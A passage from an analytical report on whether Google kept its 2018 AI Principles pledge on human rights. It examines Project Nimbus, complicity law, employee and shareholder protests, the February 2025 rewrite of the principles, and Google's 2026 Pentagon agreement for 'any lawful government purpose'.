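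Nimbus is harder to judge by its contract. The main aim was to move a government's computing onto the cloud, which is lawful, and having a defence ministry among the customers does not change that. But critics can point to the terms, which, according to The Wire's text, Israeli officials wrote partly because they expected legal challenges over the technology's use in the occupied territories. That suggests a second aim, to keep the service running whatever Israel did with it. This aim could also count, because the pledge's human rights clause was not limited to a technology's principal purpose.

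Israel can reasonably defend some of these terms. Any government would worry about a foreign company switching off its computers, and the Finance Ministry said the obligations "safeguard Israel's vital interests". That defence is less convincing for a term that prevents Google from stopping a particular abuse even if every other service keeps running. Still, protecting a customer from the consequences of wrongdoing is different from having wrongdoing as a purpose, so it would be difficult to find a breach of the pledge in the contract's terms alone.

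The critics' strongest example is the Israel Land Authority. On 19 July 2024, the International Court of Justice issued an advisory opinion that Israel's continued presence in the occupied Palestinian territory was unlawful. Such opinions are not binding, but Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told The Intercept that they are generally seen as "quite authoritative". If Google had supplied AI for allocating land to settlers, the purpose of that work would have contravened international law as the court described it. The published reports identify the authority as a customer but do not establish what it used Google's AI for.

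The case against Google is stronger if the customer's known uses of the technology count as part of its purpose. A commander in the Israeli army's computing unit said that cloud and AI services from the large technology companies had given it "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza, and security sources said the army had made extensive use of infrastructure built through Nimbus. The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that Google employees had rushed to give the military more access to AI after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. One employee warned that the Ministry of Defense might otherwise turn to Amazon. By then Google almost certainly knew that the military wanted more than office software.

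Military use is not necessarily unlawful. A UN commission of inquiry and several human rights organisations have concluded that Israel committed genocide in Gaza, which Israel denies, but a breach of the clause would also require a link between Google's AI and the violations. EFF acknowledged in 2026 that conclusive public evidence had not emerged for all the companies involved, but argued that waiting for such proof was "willful blindness" when Google's own staff had foreseen the risk. That is a good argument for human rights due diligence, which is meant to prevent harm before anyone can prove it, but a weaker argument that Google breached a clause about purpose.

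### Knowledge and complicity

A company can be legally complicit in a crime without sharing the criminal's aims. Google's executives could in theory face prosecution if the company's services facilitated a war crime or a crime against humanity. Lawyers who spoke to The Intercept said liability would depend on how much Google knew, whether it could foresee the crimes, and how directly its products contributed to them.

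The required state of mind is disputed. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, covers people who assist a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it. International tribunals applying customary law have generally required only that the person knew the help would assist the crime. Google's files would matter much more under a knowledge standard. Kalpouzos said the files suggested "at least the awareness of the likelihood of violations", though awareness of a likelihood falls short of knowing about a particular crime.

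A civil lawsuit is more likely than a prosecution, according to León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague. He said a plaintiff might have a case if they could show that Google "knew or should have known" of the risk that its software was being used in serious violations. But American courts have narrowed the law that lets foreigners sue over breaches of international law, and there is almost no precedent on whether supplying software to an army makes a company complicit in the army's crimes.

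Google can see only a limited amount of its customers' work, but this does not clearly protect it. Andreas Schüller, of the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, said that a company must react if the risk of misuse grows, and that ignoring the risk increases its exposure. The war in Gaza began more than two years after Google signed the contract, so the 2021 assessment was no longer enough. In the Asser Institute's *[Interview] Google skips due diligence for cloud services to Israel* (2025), Castellanos-Jankiewicz said that Google's acknowledged inability to do periodic checks "flies against the whole idea of due diligence". On this point the evidence against Google is strong, because it agreed to terms that would prevent it from following the UN Guiding Principles.

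### Attempts to enforce the pledge

Google's employees began protesting against Nimbus in 2021. In April 2024, some staged sit-ins at two offices, where police arrested nine people. Google fired around 50 workers over the protests. That October it also barred employees from displaying signs or writing unauthorised messages on office whiteboards, The New York Times reported. Google kept the Nimbus contract, although it had chosen not to renew the Maven contract after employees protested in 2018.

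A 2025 shareholder proposal asked for an independent report on how Alphabet checks whether customers' military, surveillance or censorship uses of its technology contribute to human rights harm. It did not ask Alphabet to cancel the contract. The proposal won 4.50 percent of the vote, according to PRI's *Report on Human Rights Risks in Conflict-Affected and High-Risk Areas*, or 562 million votes, according to TechGraph's *Alphabet Shareholders Reject All 13 Proposals, Re-elect Entire Board*. Alphabet's board had opposed it, citing the AI Principles as one reason further oversight was unnecessary, although Google had removed the principles' list of banned uses a few months earlier.

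In 2026, the investment firm Zevin Asset Management led a broader proposal on gaps in Alphabet's control over customer and user data. Its *Notice of Exempt Solicitation Pursuant to Rule 14a-6(g)* (2026) cites Nimbus as one of several examples and criticizes Google for replacing a "red line" with a discretionary framework. The proposal received 6.01 percent of the vote on 5 June. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control 52.7 percent of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry ten votes each, so outside investors could not have passed it alone. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates that support would have been 18.5 percent without those shares, assuming all their holders voted with the board. Even on that estimate, most outside investors rejected the proposal or abstained.

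One former employee has brought a legal claim against Google in Britain. Booth (2026) reported in May, in *AI engineer says Google unfairly sacked him after he protested*, that the engineer had handed out flyers at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory in London, and emailed colleagues about Google's removal of its promises on weapons and surveillance. He alleges that Google discriminated against his belief that nobody should be complicit in war crimes, and that his protests were whistleblowing. Google concluded that he had resigned, which he denies, and a spokesperson said his account "does not accurately reflect the facts". The claim concerns how Google treated him, so a tribunal could decide it without ruling on whether Nimbus broke the pledge.

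Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind who had worked on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently, resigned on 20 October 2026. After returning from maternity leave in August 2025, she asked to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused, according to Breese. She told colleagues that they could not work on "AI for good" without talking about the contract. The Pentagon agreement of April 2026 was her final reason for leaving. Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) reported that she stopped work the day after Google announced the agreement. She was one of several DeepMind employees to resign over the company's work with the American and Israeli militaries, according to Democracy Now!'s *Meet AI Engineer Who Resigned from DeepMind* (2026).

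Liguori spoke publicly despite a lifetime agreement not to disparage Google. In early November, a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce non-disparagement terms against former employees who criticised it, but Google made no similar concession on Nimbus.

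## What replaced the pledge in February 2025, and what difference has it made?

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its seven objectives and its list of banned applications with three broad principles. The new text still refers to "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", but only as a standard for Google's oversight, and it contains no bans. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work, reportedly for any lawful purpose. The rewrite made that agreement easier for Google to justify, though the 2018 human rights clause alone would probably not have prevented it.

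### The two texts

Google now groups its AI Principles under the headings "bold innovation", "responsible development and deployment", and "collaborative progress, together". Under the second, it commits itself to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", which should align with user goals, social responsibility, and the same widely accepted principles of international law and human rights that the old clause mentioned.

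| Subject | June 2018 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| International law and human rights | Google "will not design or deploy" technologies whose purpose contravenes them | Oversight, due diligence and feedback should "align with" them |
| Benefits and risks | Benefits must "substantially exceed" risks, and the project must not be on the banned list | Benefits must "substantially outweigh" risks |
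| Weapons | Banned if the principal purpose or implementation is to injure people | Not mentioned |
| Surveillance | Banned if it violates internationally accepted norms | Not mentioned, apart from a general promise to promote privacy |
| Human control | "Appropriate human direction and control" | "Appropriate human oversight" |
| Harmful uses | Google will "work to limit" harmful or abusive applications | Safeguards should "mitigate unintended or harmful outcomes" |

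A critic could try to show a breach of the old clause by pointing to a technology and its purpose, because the clause concerned what Google built. The new sentence concerns how Google supervises its work, so a critic would have to show that its oversight or due diligence was missing or inadequate. Outsiders rarely see enough of a company's internal reviews to do that.

"Align with" is also looser than a ban on anything that "contravenes" a principle, and Google does not rank the three things its oversight should align with. For a consumer product, "user goals" probably means only that the software should do what people want. But if the user is an army or a police force, its goals may conflict with other people's rights, and the text has no rule for deciding between them.

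The new wording is broader in one respect, because it omits the word "purpose". Due diligence ordinarily covers effects as well as intentions, which brings the text closer to the UN Guiding Principles. In the earlier face-matching example, a reviewer applying the 2025 text should take the police force's record into account, which the purpose test did not require. The 2018 human rights clause prohibited the custom version tied to a list of opposition members. A conscientious reviewer would still refuse to build it, but the AI Principles no longer require a refusal. The new text also does not commit Google to the public reporting and remedies that the UN Guiding Principles call for.

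The first of Google's 2018 objectives already included a balancing test, but a project also could not be on the banned list. Since February 2025, the balancing test has governed all of Google's AI work, with no absolute limits. McGregor and Ng's objection to such weighing therefore applies more widely than it did in 2018.

Google has kept this wording. A December 2025 copy of its web page, *Our AI Principles*, contains the same commitments. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' policies, found the same sentences on international law and on benefits and risks in September 2026, and had recorded no change to the page by its capture of 21 October.

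### Google's reasons

James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, and Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, explained the rewrite in Google's *Responsible AI*, a post published the same day. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, used by billions of people and becoming "as pervasive as mobile phones and the internet itself". Such wide use helps explain why Google would not want to answer for everything people do with its models, though the human rights clause did not require that, since it covered only technologies with a forbidden purpose.

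Manyika and Hassabis also pointed to shared standards in the AI frameworks published by the G7 countries, the International Organization for Standardization and individual democracies. Google had based its latest progress report on the risk management framework of NIST, the American standards agency. These frameworks can improve a company's reviews, but NIST's is voluntary, and a method for managing risk does not specify which products a company should refuse.

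Manyika and Hassabis's last argument was geopolitical. They described a global competition for AI leadership and wrote that democracies should lead, guided by "freedom, equality, and respect for human rights", and that companies and governments with these values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". This is a plausible reason for dropping a ban on weapons but a poor one for dropping the human rights clause, since a democracy that respects human rights should not need technology whose purpose is to violate them. They gave no separate reason for removing the clause.

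Their post makes a firmer promise than the AI Principles themselves. They wrote that Google would focus on AI research and applications that "stay consistent with" international law and human rights, which covers the work itself and not just its oversight. In the same sentence, they added that Google would always assess whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, but they did not say what would happen if a project passed that test and still conflicted with human rights. Google would also consider whether a customer needed "bespoke research and development" or only widely available technology, a distinction that may help explain how it has dealt with the Pentagon since.

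### The critics

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called the new mention of human rights "almost meaningless" and asked Google to describe its safeguards in detail. It noted that the European Union's AI Act restricts the use of face recognition but excludes military AI. Binding law therefore covers some of what Google had pledged, but not the part most relevant to the Pentagon.

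In *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons*, Human Rights Watch complained that Google had not explained how its products would align with human rights. It acknowledged that outsiders could not be sure how far Google had followed the old rules, but said employees had at least been able to cite them when objecting to a project. It concluded that voluntary guidelines are no substitute for enforceable law.

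Google's old ban was a firm promise, but some critics made it sound wider than it was. Human Rights Watch left out the word "purpose", which made Google appear to have promised not to build any AI that "contravenes" the accepted principles, so that a general product could break the pledge through its effects alone. In Amnesty International's *Google’s Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025), the researcher Matt Mahmoudi urged Google to "recommit" to not selling systems that "could enable serious human rights violations". Google had never promised that in the clause, and almost any cloud service could enable such violations. Amnesty's background note quotes the clause correctly. NYU Stern also quoted it correctly, but then described it as a commitment to ensure that Google was not complicit in abuses.

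### Did anything change?

Hassabis later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles". He said the fundamental requirement had always been that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risk of harm". He said Google also had to respect international law and human rights, and "that's all still in there".

Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind on 9 June 2026, quotes the interview in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). He argues that weighing each case is not a principle, because a principle has to be settled beforehand so that nobody can argue their way around it when the benefits look large. His shorter account, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, adds that Hassabis himself had announced the removal of the bans, so his claim that nothing had changed could not be true.

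Hassabis's claim that "nothing's changed" is wrong as a description of the published rules, though the texts support part of what he said. The phrase about international law and human rights remains, and Google had a balancing test from the start. Its reviewers even applied one to the surveillance item, where the wording did not provide for it. But three of the four items on the banned list had no balancing test, and Google has removed all four. Hassabis also said in the same answer that Google had "updated things recently" because the world had become more dangerous. He may have meant that the company's underlying values were the same.

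Turner is right about the removal but overstates his point about principles. A company can break a rule that benefits must substantially outweigh risks, for example by selling a product that it expects to do as much harm as good. But Google does the weighing itself and seldom publishes it, so outsiders can hardly ever prove a breach. The human rights clause was also vague, but critics could at least compare its wording with a product such as Dragonfly.

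They also disagree about whether a company should bind itself in advance. After failing to negotiate a more independent legal structure for DeepMind, Hassabis told his biographer that bright-line principles were unrealistic because "you'll probably draw the lines in the wrong places", and that it was better to earn trust and take part in decisions. Turner replies that executives who take part face the same pressure as a governance board would, with less transparency and with money and friendships at stake. Hassabis's argument is reasonable for rules about new technology, whose uses are hard to foresee, but it applies less well to the human rights clause, which referred to principles that most governments had accepted long before Google existed.

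### The Pentagon agreement

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI suppliers 180 days to accept contracts allowing "any lawful use". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the government designated it a "supply chain risk". Google signed an agreement for classified work in late April. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with such agreements.

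According to press reports that Turner quotes, the Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose", and Google must help adjust the AI's safety settings and filters if the government asks. The parties agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. Turner considers this wording non-binding. The agreement reportedly gives Google no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions.

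Google has defended its approach as giving the government access to its commercial models on "industry-standard practices and terms". When customers use a model over the internet, the company that runs it can normally check their requests for misuse. Turner doubts that this would work for classified material. He guesses that Google would install the model on isolated government servers, where the company could not see the requests.

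The human rights clause would probably not have ruled out the agreement, because Google designed its Gemini models for general use and the military can use them lawfully for many things. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of BBC reporting, mentions transport, planning and battlefield operations among the uses covered by the other companies' similar contracts. The old weapons clause would have been a more serious obstacle because it covered "implementation" as well as purpose. Google could have broken it if the Pentagon used a general model to select targets.

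Even the 2025 text is hard to reconcile with the reported terms. Google could estimate the benefits and risks of the whole contract before signing, but as Turner points out, it cannot weigh uses it does not know about. Google has also promised "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence. The Pentagon can provide human oversight of its own operations, but Google can do little due diligence after the sale if it can neither see nor veto how its AI is used.

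The rewrite removed the rule on weapons that most clearly stood in the way of the agreement, but it did not cause the agreement. The Pentagon demanded similar terms from the whole industry, and seven other companies signed. Google had also been returning to military work for years. AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) describes a strategy of steadily rebuilding that business, and Google won its place on the Pentagon's shared cloud contract in 2022, while the banned list was in force. The rewrite and the agreement both resulted partly from this strategy. If the weapons rule had still been in place, Google would have had to reinterpret it, break it, or delete it under public scrutiny while Anthropic was refusing similar terms.

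### Lawful purposes and international law

"Lawful" and "consistent with international law" overlap a great deal. The US Constitution makes treaties part of American law, and federal law punishes war crimes. But American law can permit things that international law forbids. If Congress passes a statute that conflicts with an earlier treaty, American courts apply the statute, even though this leaves the United States in breach of its obligations to other countries.

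Governments also disagree with international bodies about what treaties require. The United States has long held that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights does not apply to its conduct abroad, but the UN committee that monitors the covenant disagrees. An American agency might use AI to profile foreigners overseas in a way that its lawyers consider lawful and the committee considers a violation of privacy. The reported contract language on mass surveillance covers only domestic surveillance.

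The most practical difference is that, under the reported terms, the government decides whether a use of Google's AI is lawful. Turner gives the example of American attacks on boats off Venezuela, which had killed 215 people by late June 2026. The Pentagon insisted the attacks were legal, while independent experts identified possible war crimes, including second strikes on shipwrecked survivors. A supplier that has agreed to "any lawful government purpose" and has no veto will in practice have to accept the government's interpretation of the law. Google may still believe that a use conflicts with international law, but those terms give it no power to stop that use.

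Before Google signed, Turner had sent Hassabis a 25-page framework for dealing with this problem. He suggested that a company facing a demand for "all lawful use" should insist on seeing the legal memoranda behind the intended uses, and refuse any uses that failed its own standards. The framework also required human control over each use of force and barred AI from turning bulk data into profiles of people who were not already under investigation. Hassabis referred it to senior policy staff, who, according to Turner, never gave him an assessment. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, but argues that Google could then have refused to sign.

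### The drone-swarm contest

Google turned down one military project after the rewrite. In early 2026 it entered a $100 million Pentagon prize contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, and its proposal was one of those selected. On 11 February it told the government it was withdrawing. Bloomberg News, which Turner quotes, reviewed records that mentioned an internal ethics review before the decision. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing".

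This is good evidence that Google's reviewers could still object to a project without a banned list, and Turner accepts that the review process has "teeth that bite, at least sometimes". The evidence about human rights is weaker, because the published account does not give the reviewers' reasons. They may have worried about weapons in general, and the official explanation may also have been partly true.

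The drone-swarm contest would have required bespoke software with an obvious military use, whereas the April agreement gave the Pentagon access to general models. Manyika and Hassabis had said this distinction would matter. If Google applies it consistently, the company may refuse to build a weapon system and still supply a model that someone else puts into one. Turner makes a similar criticism, that under a contract for any lawful use, Google's reviewers may never receive the warning signs they had in the drone case.

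### Staff protest

Google employees tried to stop the agreement before the company signed it. In February about 250 of them petitioned Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to oppose any deal that crossed "basic red lines" on weapons and surveillance. Dean later signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. In April a larger group wrote to Pichai, asking Google to refuse all classified work because harmful uses could happen without employees knowing. ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* counted more than 560 signatures, including those of more than 20 directors, vice presidents and senior DeepMind researchers, and Turner puts the eventual total above 600.

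Google signed anyway, and Nolan judged that employees had less leverage than in 2018. But the earlier revolt still had some influence. In March, people familiar with the negotiations said that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had given up Project Maven, and that staff signatures on the Anthropic brief added to their concerns.

In May, DeepMind employees in Britain sought recognition for two unions, the CWU and Unite. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, described the effort as a bid to form the first union at a frontier AI laboratory. Google told AFP that there had been "no vote to unionise" at that stage.

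In June, *"Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass"* (Collins, 2026) reported that a Google director was resigning over the military contracts. Turner identifies him as René Mayrhofer, who worked on Android security. In October, the BBC spoke to several technology workers who had left DeepMind or were about to, including Sofia Liguori. *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes the BBC's interview with Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who had resigned earlier that month. Kirsch said Google seemed to have no veto over the Pentagon's use of its AI and "limited visibility into how it's being deployed".

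These resignations followed more directly from the Pentagon agreement than from the rewrite, and Liguori also objected to Google's work for Israel. But the rewrite did affect the dispute between Google and its critics. The BBC compared the employees' complaints with the current AI Principles, which refer to human oversight and international law, so critics still had a text to cite, contrary to what Human Rights Watch had feared. Google cited the same text in its defence, saying that its process for public-sector contracts included compliance with its "acceptable use policies and AI principles". Under the old list of banned uses, the company would have had to explain why a project did not fall under the ban.

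### The 2026 reorganisation

In August 2026 Google decided to move its AI responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that some people inside Google feared the team would lose independence and become worse at finding risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also mentioned concern about the team's access.

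These reports do not link the move to the rewrite of the AI Principles. It was part of a wider, mainly commercial overhaul. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reported that Google was concentrating its AI leadership in California to speed up work on Gemini, and that Hassabis had moved from chief executive of DeepMind to a strategic role as chairman. Dean left at about the same time to found a company, and Turner notes that no public information connects his departure with the Pentagon.

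The team also seems to have worked mainly on the dangers of the models themselves. According to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, the team's specialists assess Gemini for risks that include chemical, biological and nuclear threats. They may have had little say over military contracts. Still, Google's remaining commitment on human rights depends on the quality of its oversight. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes expert reviews, "guided by our AI Principles", before the launch of a model or product. If the reviewers become less independent, that commitment weakens even though its wording stays the same.
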